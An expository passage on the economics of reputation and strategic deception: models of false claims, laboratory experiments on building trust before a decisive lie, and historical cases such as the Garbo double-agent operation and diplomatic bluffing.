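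These figures assume that strategic senders are never bound. If they were bound as often as honest ones, a claim from a sender with a reputation of 0.8 would be true with probability 0.68, the figure calculated earlier for the merchant, and the receiver would pay at any reputation above 0.31. The receiver therefore needs to know how often senders who would lie about being bound are actually bound, and cannot learn this from a record of honest reports.

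Repeated claims become less credible. Each claim multiplies the odds that the sender is honest by 0.3. If a sender's reputation, the probability that it is honest, starts at 0.9 and it makes the claim in every dispute, its reputation falls to 0.73 after the first claim, 0.45 after the second and 0.20 after the third. The receiver should pay on the first two claims and then refuse. A patient strategic sender would do better to copy honest senders by making the claim in only 30 per cent of disputes. Its reputation would then stay at 0.9 as long as receivers kept paying, and it could succeed with any reputation above 0.38.

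In this example, refusing to pay reveals whether the sender's claim to be bound was true. If the sender goes to trial, it was bound and must be honest, and if it gives way, the claim was false. But a receiver who will never meet the sender again has no reason to test the claim for the benefit of others. At a reputation of 0.8, refusing costs the receiver 4.1 in expectation, while paying costs 2. Each new receiver therefore pays, so the claims that succeed most easily go untested.

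### When a false claim pays

The sender's side of the example is also an application, though it uses the same trade-off between present and future as the published models. Let *g* be what an unbound sender gains if the receiver gives way, and let *t* be the probability that the receiver resists. If the receiver resists, the sender backs down, gains nothing and loses credibility with a present value of *V*. A false claim pays if

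(1 − *t*)*g* > *tV*,

or equivalently if *t* is less than *g*/(*g* + *V*).

At a discount factor of 0.9, future trust was worth 3 to the builder in the previous section. A false recommendation that gained 1 wasn't worthwhile, because the mayor always discovered it. A false claim to be bound, with the same gain, is worthwhile as long as receivers resist less than a quarter of the time. If the gain is 20, it is worthwhile as long as they resist less than 87 per cent of the time.

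The loss is smaller if receivers eventually forgive. In Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002), a model of diplomacy as repeated cheap talk, a state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating in the near future. If the builder lost all trust for only five periods, *V* would fall from 3 to 1.2, and a false claim that gained 1 would be worth making if receivers resisted less than 45 per cent of the time.

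A sender may also be found out after the receiver has given way, perhaps because a former employee talks. If this happens with probability *d*, the condition becomes

(1 − *t*)*g* > [*t* + (1 − *t*)*d*]*V*.

If a lie gains the sender 1 and future trust is worth 3, a 10 per cent chance of later discovery lowers the rate of resistance needed to deter the lie from 25 to 19 per cent. A one-in-three chance deters it even if receivers never resist. Later audits can therefore deter lying without receivers having to take the risk of resisting.

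The condition also explains why strategic senders in the patent dispute always claim to be bound when they expect no further disputes. If their reputation is above 0.68, the receiver always pays, so *t* is zero and the sender loses nothing by making a false claim. Below 0.68, if receivers always refused, exposure would deter strategic senders from making the claim. Only bound senders would then make it, so receivers should pay.

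In equilibrium, both sides randomise. At a reputation of 0.5, strategic senders make the claim 48 per cent of the time, which brings the probability that it is true to exactly 5/13. Receivers refuse with probability *g*/(*g* + *V*), which leaves strategic senders indifferent. This calculation treats *V* as fixed and ignores how accepted claims affect reputation.

When the gain is 1 and future trust is worth 3, receivers refuse 25 per cent of claims to be bound. If the gain rises to 20, they refuse 87 per cent. This change hurts honest senders most, because they make the claim only when it is true, yet it still leads to a trial 87 per cent of the time. A sender who is really bound therefore has a strong reason to offer better evidence than its word.

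Slantchev argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a signal of resolve is credible only if an irresolute sender would not have sent it even knowing that it would convince the opponent. A bare claim to be bound fails this test, because an unbound sender would also make it if it worked. The minutes of the board's vote would pass if they were hard to forge, and so would a phone call to the other party to the merchant's agreement. Schelling's visible bet with a third party is different because it binds a sender who was free before making it.

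Partial collateral can also make a good reputation more effective. Lukyanov finds that some borrowers would take a loan backed by both reputation and collateral, but not by either alone. The collateral makes lending safe enough to begin, and a later fall in its price gives borrowers a chance to show that they are honest. A merchant could similarly offer to pay the miller a penalty if the agreement did not exist. The offer would be worth something only if the miller had a real chance of finding out.

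### Predictions

Experiments or field records could contradict each of the following predictions. The first three come from published models, and the others come from the patent example and the condition for a profitable false claim.

- *Accepted claims.* Suppose two senders have the same record of checked reports, and one has also made ten binding claims that receivers accepted. Kreps and Wilson's reasoning implies that receivers should not trust that sender more on account of the ten claims.
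- *Temptation.* In Lukyanov's model, a kept promise raises trust more when breaking it would have paid more. Ten promises kept at no cost should count for less than one kept at a large loss.
- *Forced actions.* Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem implies that a patient sender whose promises nobody believes can gain if an experimenter occasionally removes one of its options at random, tells receivers that this happens, and shows them only whether it kept its word.
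- *Frequency of real binding.* With the payoffs in the patent dispute and a reputation of 0.8, receivers should pay when honest senders are bound 30 per cent of the time and refuse when they are bound 10 per cent of the time, even if the senders' past records are identical.
- *Later discovery.* If receivers always give way, false binding claims should become rare once the chance of later discovery exceeds *g*/*V*. Revealing the truth after the event should therefore reduce lying even if no receiver becomes more willing to resist.
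- *Last encounters.* Strategic senders who expect many more disputes should claim to be bound about as often as honest senders do. In a dispute that they know to be the last, they should make the claim whenever they expect it to work, so false claims should cluster there.
- *Higher stakes.* For senders with middling reputations, a larger gain from a successful bluff should make receivers refuse more often. Senders who are really bound should then end up in more costly conflicts, although their own honesty has not changed.

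## Laboratory experiments on building trust and then lying

The theories described so far assume that players work out what a strategic sender would do and respond correctly. Experimenters can test this assumption in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and know which messages were false. Ettinger and Jehiel tested it with the two-state game from which the earlier examples take their payoffs.

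### A game with one decisive round

Between 2007 and 2019, 417 people, mostly undergraduates at a Paris university, took part in 23 sessions. In a baseline session, ten subjects played receivers, eight played senders, and two computer programs played the honest senders. They played five games of twenty rounds each, with senders and receivers randomly paired before each game. The fifth round was decisive, with a stake of 5. After every round, receivers learned whether the message had been true.

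Receivers knew that one sender in five was a machine, but in the baseline sessions they didn't know that the human senders gained from receivers' mistakes. Senders couldn't choose how often to lie. Each had to send nine, ten or eleven false messages in total, and a sender who had used up one kind of message had to send the other kind for the rest of the game. Ettinger and Jehiel imposed these totals because they wanted to study when people lie, not whether they are willing to.

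The human senders used the deceptive tactic in 28 per cent of games, twice the 14 per cent that the equilibrium predicts. Over the first five rounds, with a stake of 1 worth 100 points, senders who used it earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for senders who first lied before the fifth round. In equilibrium both groups should earn about 238 points, so receivers did worse against both groups than the equilibrium predicts. The tactic's advantage also appears when Ettinger and Jehiel compare averages for the ten baseline sessions. When each game is tested separately, the advantage is statistically significant only in the first and third.

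The gap between the message and the number a receiver picks measures the receiver's distrust. Among receivers who had seen no lie, the gap averaged 0.33 in the first round, fell to about 0.29 in the fifth and 0.11 by the ninth, and then stayed around 0.075. After a single lie, the gap averaged 0.475, close to the theoretical value of ½.

Receivers who had seen no lie were generally too suspicious given how the senders behaved, but they were too trusting in the decisive fifth round. Machines were the senders in 100 of the 500 baseline games, and human senders used the deceptive tactic in about 112 of the other 400. Hardly any human told the truth in all of the first five rounds. A fifth message that followed four true ones was therefore false about half the time, so receivers should have ignored it and chosen about ½.

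Of the receivers who reached the decisive round without seeing a lie, 57 per cent had grown steadily more trusting and trusted the fifth message most of all. Another 24 per cent grew more trusting for four rounds and then turned cautious. Over the first five rounds, the cautious group earned 695 points on average, while the trusting group earned 615.

### Receivers who treat the lie rate as constant

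Ettinger and Jehiel had already developed an explanation for this kind of mistake. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), a working paper behind a theory they published in 2010, defines deception as choosing actions that lead others to a wrong inference in order to profit from it. Deceived people know how others behave on average across a group of situations, called an analogy class, but not in each situation. They apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to averages that are too coarse.

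One of their examples is the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. With illustrative numbers, suppose half of all people are manipulative and the other half are honest. Honest people always make eye contact, but manipulative people do so only when a favour is at stake, which is in one conversation out of five. A listener who knows only these average rates and sees a speaker make eye contact puts the probability that the speaker is honest at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.83. When a favour is at stake, the correct probability is still 0.5, because everyone makes eye contact then.

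Ettinger and Jehiel connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. In a well-known demonstration, some people wrote difficult quiz questions and others tried to answer them. The answerers then rated themselves as less able than the questioners, even though each questioner had drawn on their own obscure knowledge.

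In the twenty-round game, a receiver who reasons this way puts all the rounds into one class and makes the naive calculation described earlier. After four true messages, this gives the fifth only a 0.10 chance of being false. The calculation assumes that 5 of every 80 human senders have not yet lied after four rounds. In the experiment, about 22 of every 80 had not yet lied.

The full account, called analogy-based sequential equilibrium, assumes that three-quarters of the players on each side are naive and one-quarter sophisticated. Naive senders don't see that today's message affects tomorrow's trust, so they lie at random. All sophisticated senders use the deceptive tactic. Sophisticated receivers copy the naive ones for four rounds, so that the sender doesn't notice anything unusual, and then choose ½ in the fifth.

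The table gives the distrust that each kind of receiver would show as long as no lie has occurred. The equilibrium column follows from the lying rates given earlier.

| Round | Sequential equilibrium | Naive receiver | Sophisticated receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 (decisive) | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

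Against a naive receiver, the deceptive tactic earns 36 points in the first four rounds and 405 in the fifth. Against a sophisticated receiver, it earns 161 in total. Since three in four receivers are naive, a sender can expect about 371 points from the tactic, compared with 236 from lying at once. In this account, the tactic is worthwhile if between about 20 and 57 per cent of players are sophisticated.

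The account fits the data only partly. The senders' 28 per cent is weak support, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of sophisticated players to match it. The receivers' behaviour is a better test, because the same share has to fit it too. The account predicts that 25 per cent of receivers will turn cautious in the decisive round, and 24 per cent did. It predicts that caution will be worth 80 points, and it was worth 79. But only 57 per cent of receivers behaved like naive ones, compared with the predicted 75 per cent, and about a fifth behaved like neither naive nor sophisticated ones. The deceptive tactic's advantage was 69 points, about half the predicted 135. Ettinger and Jehiel also used a statistical method that allows for mistakes and for a third group of consistently sceptical receivers, and it classified 55 per cent as naive, 30 per cent as sophisticated and 15 per cent as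 sceptical.

### Changing the machines, the stake and the ending

Ettinger and Jehiel ran four other versions of the game. In one, only a tenth of senders were machines. In another, the decisive round counted ten times as much as the others. In a third, receivers knew that human senders gained from their mistakes. In the last, the game stopped after the decisive round and senders could lie as often as they liked.

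The last column below is calculated from the observed frequencies. It is an upper bound because it does not account for humans who told the truth in all five rounds.

| Version | Deceptive tactic in equilibrium | Deceptive tactic observed | Highest possible chance that the fifth message was false after four true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 28% | 0.53 |
| One machine in ten | 7.5% | 25% | 0.69 |
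| Decisive round worth ten | 18% | 19% | 0.43 |
| Senders' payoffs known | 14% | 19% | 0.43 |
| Game stops after round five | 14% | 5% | 0.17 |

With fewer machines, strategic senders should be less likely to build trust and then lie, because a clean record earns them less trust, but they hardly changed their behaviour. After four true messages, the fifth was then considerably more likely to be false than true, so receivers would have done best to act as if it were false.

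By Sobel's reasoning, raising the stakes in the decisive round should make building trust and then lying more common. The observed rate with higher stakes was 19 per cent, which happens to be close to the equilibrium figure for that version but is below the baseline's 28 per cent. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that higher stakes draw more attention to the round, so more receivers become cautious and some senders anticipate this. The share of cautious receivers was slightly higher, but the comparison rests on three sessions.

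In sessions where receivers knew the senders' motives, the deceptive tactic still earned more than other plans in the first two games (375 and 386 points, against 298 and 257). From the third game on, it had no advantage. Receivers who had met a deceiver learned the most. By the last two games, 60 per cent of them turned cautious in the decisive round, compared with 17 per cent of those who had never met one. The gap was smaller in the baseline sessions, at 30 per cent against 3 per cent. Because the computer assigned partners at random, the difference is probably due to meeting a deceiver and not to the kind of receiver who met one.

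Receivers who knew the senders' motives came closer to equilibrium after being deceived once, but the baseline receivers as a group did not. The share of baseline receivers who trusted the decisive message more than any other was 56 per cent in both the first two games and the fifth.

The version that stopped after round five produced the most surprising result. In equilibrium the last fifteen rounds make no difference, because every strategic sender has lied by the fifth. Yet only 5 per cent of senders used the deceptive tactic, not much more than the 3 per cent expected if they had tossed a coin in every round. A clean record was therefore good evidence that the sender was a machine, but receivers were more suspicious than in any other version. Their distrust in the fifth round averaged 0.38, although the true chance of a lie was at most 0.17.

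Neither theory explains this. Removing the quota of lies is unlikely to be the reason, because Ettinger and Jehiel reported in a 2016 draft that senders in a twenty-round game behaved much the same without quotas as with them. They suggest that subjects are less inclined to expect others to reason naively when the decisive round is also the last. The result makes it harder to generalise from the baseline, since many real betrayals end the relationship.

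### Other explanations

Most receivers did not become warier in the decisive round than in the one before. Believing that there were more machines than the instructions said would have made them more trusting, but it would not explain this pattern, because under equilibrium reasoning they should become warier whatever share of machines they have in mind. Senders used the deceptive tactic more often than the equilibrium predicts, whereas they should have used it less often if players had overlooked the extra weight of the fifth round.

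People might also aim for the best choice but make random errors. Ettinger and Jehiel couldn't solve the game with such errors, but they doubt that errors would make the deceptive tactic more common than in equilibrium, since completely random play produces it only 3 per cent of the time. The tactic was also more profitable when the decisive round was worth ten, yet senders didn't use it more often.

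The most serious rival explanation is level-*k* reasoning, which assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. If the simplest receivers believe everything, a sender who thinks one step further will use the deceptive tactic. Receivers who expect this will believe the first four messages completely and then bet heavily against the fifth. Senders who expect that response will tell the truth in all five rounds. The theory explains why people readily think of the deceptive tactic, but almost no receivers bet this way and almost no senders told the truth in every round.

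The instructions may also partly explain why receivers used the naive calculation. Receivers heard one statistic about human senders, that they lie half the time, and the naive calculation is the obvious way to use it. In the baseline, receivers didn't know what senders wanted, so it is hard to call this calculation a mistake. The first two games with known payoffs are better evidence of naivety, though receivers heard the same statistic there too. The experiment therefore shows that people misuse an average they are given, but it is weaker evidence about receivers who have to form their own impression of how often strangers lie.

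### Loans that people repay until near the end

Behavior was closer to equilibrium in an older experiment on reputation. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had subjects play a lending game eight times in a row. A lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets the loan decides whether to repay. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but with a small probability the experimenters set a borrower's payoffs so that repaying is better. In equilibrium, borrowers who earn more by keeping the money repay early on, to look like those who earn more by repaying, and default more and more often as the end approaches.

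After many repetitions of the eight-period game, subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though they repaid more often and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt found that this difference would make sense if lenders privately added 0.17 to the stated probability that a borrower prefers to repay. They call this a "homemade" prior, a belief that subjects bring to the laboratory because they expect some people to be decent whatever the payoffs.

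Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation. When other experimenters repeated the game with the same payoffs, they found much the same behaviour. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, subjects responded systematically but not in the direction the theory predicts, and no homemade prior of this type could account for this response.

The lending game may be easier to learn for two reasons. First, its borrowers benefit in every period from looking trustworthy, whereas a strategic sender in the Paris experiment loses by telling the truth to a trusting receiver and recovers the loss in a single round. Ettinger and Jehiel stress this difference. Second, subjects in the lending game had many repetitions in which to discover when borrowers default, whereas receivers in the Paris experiment met the deceptive tactic only occasionally, and the baseline sessions had only five games. This difference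 fits Ettinger and Jehiel's finding that receivers improved mainly after a sender had deceived them.

### Promises and past conduct

In both games, the receiver could watch the same partner build a record. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, instead gave people a new partner in every round and compared two sources of information: what the partner promised and what the partner had done last time.

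The 240 subjects, students at two English universities, played a trust game. An investor who keeps the money gets 2, and the other player, the allocator, gets nothing. If the investor invests it, the allocator can either split the proceeds, so that both get 4, or keep all 8. An investor who cares only about money should invest if the chance of a split is above one half. After five ordinary rounds, one group continued as before for ten more. In a second group, allocators first sent a message saying they would split or keep. In a third, investors saw the allocator's most recent choice. A fourth group had both the message and the information about the most recent choice.

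| Information for the investor | Investors who invested | Allocators who split after an investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 41% |
| Message | 41% | 40% |
| Last choice | 63% | 82% |
| Message and last choice | 71% | 88% |

Messages made no significant difference, with or without a record. A promise to split persuaded some investors in the early rounds, but the effect wore off. The allocator's previous choice mattered much more. Investors trusted 83 per cent of allocators who had split last time and 18 per cent of those who had kept the money.

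The record changed allocators' behaviour as well as informing investors. Allocators split twice as often when they knew the next investor would see what they did. In the final round, which no later investor would see, both splitting and investing fell sharply, and splitting dropped to about the level of the groups without records. So investors understood, at least roughly, that a good record matters less when the allocator has no reputation left to protect. Most receivers in Paris did the opposite. One reason may be that everybody here knew which round was last, whereas receivers in Paris could recognise the danger of the fifth round only by thinking through the sender's plan.

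Promises can still have value in other settings. In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, an anonymous partner could only choose between two fixed messages. They note that free conversation, especially face to face, usually increases cooperation in similar games. In their earlier work, allocators who broke a promise to split the money lost a sum held in escrow, and cooperation became very common once this penalty was high enough. The penalty worked like Schelling's bet because the investor could see it.

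### Honesty that the receiver pays for

A long relationship did not make senders more honest about facts. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa (2020) note that senders in one-shot experiments usually tell the truth more often than theory predicts. Their own senders, who dealt repeatedly with the same receiver, mostly did not, even though an honest equilibrium was available.

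In their game, the sender learns whether an investment is good or bad, each equally likely, and recommends it or not. The receiver then invests fully, partly or not at all, and the sender earns 1, 1/3 or 0 respectively. A receiver who ignores the sender invests partly. The discount factor is 3/4, so by the one-lie condition, future trust is worth three times what it adds to the sender's average income per round.

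If the receiver follows every recommendation exactly, an honest sender earns ½ a round on average. That is only 1/6 more than the sender would earn if the receiver ignored the recommendations, so future trust is worth ½. Falsely recommending a bad investment gains the sender 1, which is more than that trust is worth, so the sender will lie. If the receiver instead rewards honest bad news by still investing partially, the honest sender earns 2/3 a round on average and future trust is worth 1. A lie then gains only 2/3, so the sender does better by being honest. Wilson and Vespa call this reward an "information rent".

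Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, give the results for the last eight relationships in each version. Senders reported a bad investment honestly only 26 per cent of the time, and receivers invested fully in just 28 per cent of the good ones. Across all relationships, senders with a fixed partner lied about bad investments 11 percentage points less often than senders who changed partners every round, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

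When partners could chat, honesty about bad investments rose to 80 per cent and full investment in good ones to 86 per cent. The arrangement with the rent came up in about three-quarters of the conversations, and punishment for breaking it came up in only 7 per cent of those. Pairs who discussed the arrangement were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good project. This is only a correlation, since cooperative pairs may be more likely to raise the idea. But it suggests that the silent pairs failed because they couldn't agree on how to share the gains, not because they were unwilling to be honest.

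Why a sender was honest matters to anyone reading the sender's record. The senders in the chat version would look very trustworthy after ten rounds, but their record would show only that the receiver had been paying enough to keep them honest. It would not show that they would report honestly when a lie was worth twenty times as much.

### Lies that nobody can catch

In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2021), Tergiman and Villeval let senders choose how risky a lie to tell. A project manager sees three cards, each of which has a star with probability ½, and tells an investor how many stars there are. An investment succeeds if one card, drawn at random from the three, has a star. Both players see the drawn card even if the investor doesn't invest, but the investor never sees the other two.

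A manager who announces three stars and has none is always exposed, because the card turned over will be blank. With one star, the same lie is exposed two times in three, and with two stars, one time in three. But a manager who falsely announces two stars is never exposed, because a manager who really had two could turn over either a star or a blank. Tergiman and Villeval call this a deniable lie.

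Over 92 per cent of managers lied at least once. When managers met a new investor each time, up to 97 per cent of the liars told lies that could be exposed. When they kept the same investor, the riskiest lies almost disappeared, because investors often refused to deal again with someone they had caught lying. Deniable lies were equally frequent in both cases. Investors didn't punish these lies, and managers who relied on them earned more.

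An investor could in principle notice the pattern. After announcing two stars, a manager who does so whenever the true number is two or fewer will turn over a star 43 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an honest manager. But as in Bénabou and Laroque's model, it takes many draws to tell the two apart. Investors were still better off than in a version without announcements, because some announcements were informative.

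This experiment comes closest to the grain merchant's private agreement. Reputation made managers more careful about statements that a card could contradict, but had no visible effect on their other statements. A record with no detected lies may therefore reflect careful choice of what to lie about more than honesty. Because the experiment used fixed pairs, it also leaves out information that receivers could pass to each other. *Deception and reputation: An experimental test of reporting systems* (Behnk and colleagues, 2019) examines that possibility.

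### Students, small sums and honest machines

Subjects in the Paris experiment earned an average of €15.45 for about an hour and a half. Dividing that among five games, and then among the rounds in proportion to their stakes, makes each decisive round worth about 65 cents. Even with a weight of ten, the decisive round made up only about a third of the total stake in the game, whereas the merchant's contract was worth several years of trade. These sessions can't show whether people become more careful when a mistake would ruin them, or whether higher stakes would lead more senders to tell fifty-two truths before lying. The experiment's one comparison of stakes went against the theory.

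The subjects were students, two-fifths of them studying economics, and they were new to the game. Professional negotiators and intelligence officers have often met deceivers before. If they learn as much from a single bad experience as subjects did in the sessions with known payoffs, they should be harder to fool than the students were. But Ettinger and Jehiel observe that novices keep replacing experienced people, and a professional may face only one or two decisive rounds in a career.

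The rules also made lying part of the game, so senders with a quota of ten lies had no reason to feel guilty about them. These senders could choose only between "0" and "1", whereas liars outside the laboratory have to make up a story and answer questions about it. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the possibility that familiar findings about cheap talk depend on such restricted messages, and describes an experiment that lets some senders write freely.

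The main limitation of the results is that the honest senders were machines. Receivers were told exactly how many senders were honest, and were guaranteed that those senders would never err or shade their advice, and would tell the truth however much they could gain by lying. The miller has neither the figure nor the guarantee. An honest person may have told the truth for a year without facing a strong temptation, and may not know what they would do in the decisive round. A machine that tells the truth in the fifth round is only following its program, so its behavior doesn't show how many people with clean records would do the same.

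## Evidence from spies, states and markets

The Paris students played for cents, whereas spies, governments and traders have built trust over years and staked armies and livelihoods on it. Their histories show what people do when the stakes in a decisive period are high. But nobody controlled the conditions, and in most cases something other than reputation could also explain the outcome.

### Garbo and the Double-Cross System

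During the Second World War, the British security service MI5 caught German spies in Britain and persuaded many of them to keep reporting to Germany under its direction. This became known as the Double-Cross System. The Oxford historian J. C. Masterman chaired the committee that decided what true information the agents could send. German intelligence officers faced the problem in Sobel's model, because an agent might be a friend working for Germany or an enemy working for Britain.

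The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard with the codename Garbo, who had persuaded German intelligence to recruit him so that he could betray it. He and his MI5 case officer invented a network of more than twenty informants and mixed accurate reports with harmless false ones. In November 1942, Garbo wrote that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The report was true and pointed to the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived after them. Garbo's German controllers praised the report and regretted the delay.

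Early on 6 June 1944, Garbo tried to warn the Germans that the invasion of France had begun, but too late to help them. Three days later he sent a long message falsely arguing that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces around Calais for weeks, and that summer they awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

This looks like the deceptive tactic on a grand scale, and Masterman later wrote that the British had long had a final great deception in mind. But Garbo's true reports hurt Britain much less than telling the truth hurts an enemy in Sobel's model, where the receiver can act on each true report. The letter about the convoy was accurate but useless to the Germans. A German officer who considered only its accuracy would have trusted Garbo more after reading it, even though it was almost no evidence of his loyalty, because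 sending it did MI5 so little harm.

The attack on Calais never came, but this did not expose Garbo as a liar, because even an honest prediction about someone else's plans can fail if the plans change. He told his controllers that the Normandy landings had gone so well that the Allied commanders had diverted troops there. They accepted this, much as investors in Bénabou and Laroque's model may accept that a journalist was honestly mistaken.

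It is harder to say how much Garbo's record contributed to the German error. Calais was the shortest crossing, and German commanders already expected an attack there. The Allies had built a dummy army in south-east England, with inflatable tanks and false radio traffic. German analysts had also overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain, which made a second landing plausible. British codebreakers could see that the Germans valued Garbo's reports, but this doesn't prove that the reports kept the troops at Calais.

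Crawford uses D-Day, with the dummy army as the message, to illustrate his puzzle about why an enemy's cheap talk would fool anyone. The Allies' choice of message is puzzling too. Even if they expected the Germans to believe it, they could have gained more by feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais, because an undefended Calais would have been worth more to them than an undefended Normandy. A trusted agent helps to explain why the Germans believed the message, but not why the Allies chose it. One plausible reason is that confirming what an enemy already expects is easier than changing the enemy's mind. If so, the deception worked partly because of what the Germans already expected, and popular accounts give Garbo too much of the credit. Crawford acknowledges that the real history was much more complex than his example.

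Other double agents supported Garbo's story, and the Germans could not know that MI5 controlled them all. Suppose a German officer thought that each agent had a 0.2 chance of working for the British. If the agents were independent, the chance that all three were false would be 0.008. If MI5 controlled either all of them or none, it would be 0.2. Three clean records therefore gave the Germans little more evidence than one, because the British, as Masterman later wrote, had in effect run the whole German spy system in Britain.

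### The captured Red Orchestra radios

The Germans tried something similar against the Soviet Union. They captured several radio operators from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in western Europe, and persuaded some of them to keep transmitting to Moscow. At first the messages included accurate and important information, presumably to preserve Moscow's trust until a lie could do serious damage.

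Moscow trusted the network because of what its loyal operators had sent, and the Germans benefited from that trust when they took over the radios. A record can thus mislead a receiver even when every report in it came from an honest sender. However, Moscow had some reason for suspicion because it knew the Germans could locate transmitters.

The plan did not fully succeed. Leopold Trepper, a leader of the network who pretended to cooperate after his arrest in 1942, later said he had smuggled a warning to Moscow through French Communists. No German deception on the scale of Garbo's followed. This may have been because of Trepper's warning, because Moscow was already suspicious, or because German commanders had grown unwilling to give away true military information. Trepper's memoir is a major source for the story, and he had a strong motive to stress his loyalty, since the Soviet authorities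 imprisoned him after the war.

The Germans' purpose is also uncertain. They may have been building trust for one major deception, or they may have mainly wanted to read Moscow's questions, which showed what Soviet commanders did and didn't know. Accurate messages would have kept the channel open in either case, so an observer who saw only those messages could not tell which purpose the Germans had.

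### When to spend an asset

Using a double agent, a cracked code or a secret weapon may reveal it, so the owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) argues that the owner should wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold.

Suppose the stake in each round depends on the roll of a die. The player either keeps the asset and pays the number rolled, in dollars, or spends it, collects twice that number and ends the game. Someone who waits for a three or more will pay an average of 75 cents while waiting, then spend the asset on an average roll of 4.5 for $9, for a net gain of $8.25. Axelrod gives the same figure, compared with $7 for spending the asset at once, $7.80 for a threshold of two, $8 for four and $6 for five. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average.

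Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in computer systems and compared them with double agents. Their version replaces the cost of waiting with the risk of discovery. Let *s* be the current stake, *w* the discount factor and *V* the value of the asset. The asset survives to the next period with probability *P* if its owner doesn't use it and with probability *S* if its owner does. Using it now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and holding it is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore use it when

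*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The value *V* itself depends on the threshold. If the stake reaches the threshold with probability *q*, and averages *G* when it does, then

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

The table applies these formulas to a double agent who is exposed by any lie, so *S* is zero. The discount factor is 0.9, and all six stakes are equally likely.

| Possible stakes | Chance that an unused agent survives each period | Value of the agent | Smallest stake worth a lie |
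|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 8 |

When a few events matter far more than the rest, the owner waits longer before using a double agent. In the second row, a double agent tells the truth at every stake up to 8, so telling the truth at those stakes is no evidence of loyalty. Telling the truth once at a stake of 16 would prove loyalty. In the third row, the receiver is better at catching double agents, and their owner uses them sooner and for smaller gains.

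The calculation leaves out the victim's reasoning by treating the stakes and the chance of success as independent of what the victim expects. Sobel's receiver, by contrast, knows when an enemy would want to lie. Axelrod partly fills this gap by suggesting that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. Most of the Paris receivers made a similar mistake in the decisive round. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that nothing ought to be trusted once the stakes are high enough, but Axelrod replies that people still have to trust something in those situations.

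Axelrod also suggests that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, as in a gradual withdrawal of troops, so that neither side ever has a strong reason to break it. The mayor used the same protection by approving the builder's project in phases.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases, but these test it only weakly. In one, the Stuxnet computer worm disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm relied on four unknown software flaws that someone might soon have discovered and repaired, so the model correctly implies early use. In another, Iran attacked the computers of the Saudi oil company Aramco with what looked like a hastily written program. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran's leaders saw high stakes in showing that they were not passive, and then count the quick attack as a success for the model.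 The timing of an attack can't contradict the model if an analyst is free to infer the stakes from that timing.

### States caught bluffing

In October 1950, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials thought he was bluffing, the troops crossed, and China entered the war. Anne Sartori, whose model of diplomacy appeared in *The Might of the Pen*, argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that China had damaged its credibility by making threats over Taiwan that it didn't carry out, which would explain why American officials didn't believe a true warning.

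Sartori's argument is about a reputation for honesty, which differs from a reputation for resolve, or willingness to fight. A government that openly gives way over a minor island may look less willing to fight, but it has told the truth, so other governments have a reason to believe it when it later threatens war over something vital. A government that threatens war over the island and then backs down may lose both reputations.

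American officials also had other reasons to doubt China's warning over Korea. They distrusted the Indian ambassador who passed it on, and many thought China too weak after its civil war to take on the United States. They might have dismissed the warning even if China had never threatened Taiwan.

Sartori also tests the theory statistically on the escalation of international disputes. A larger sample reduces the influence of any single ambassador, but the researcher still has to decide which threats were bluffs. A state that threatens war and then backs down may have meant the threat and changed its mind after learning how strong its opponent was. When a bluff succeeds, the opponent gives in without testing it. The data can therefore show what happens to states that others believe they caught bluffing, but not how often states bluff.

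A reputation for honesty may belong to a country or to its leader, and Guisinger and Smith (2002) model both cases in *Honest Threats*. In both, leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. If the reputation belongs to the leader, citizens have an incentive to remove a leader caught bluffing. This gives the leader another reason to be honest, so diplomacy should work better when citizens can remove their leaders.

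Some evidence fits this prediction. In militarised disputes between 1816 and 1980, target states were less likely to respond with force when a democracy had started the dispute. But this pattern has other possible explanations. Open debate in a democracy may reveal what the government intends, voters may punish leaders for backing down whether or not they had been honest, and democracies may choose different disputes from other states. In case studies of crises, leaders' fear of punishment at home was at most a secondary influence, and authoritarian governments facing democratic threats did not perceive that fear in the way the theory predicts.

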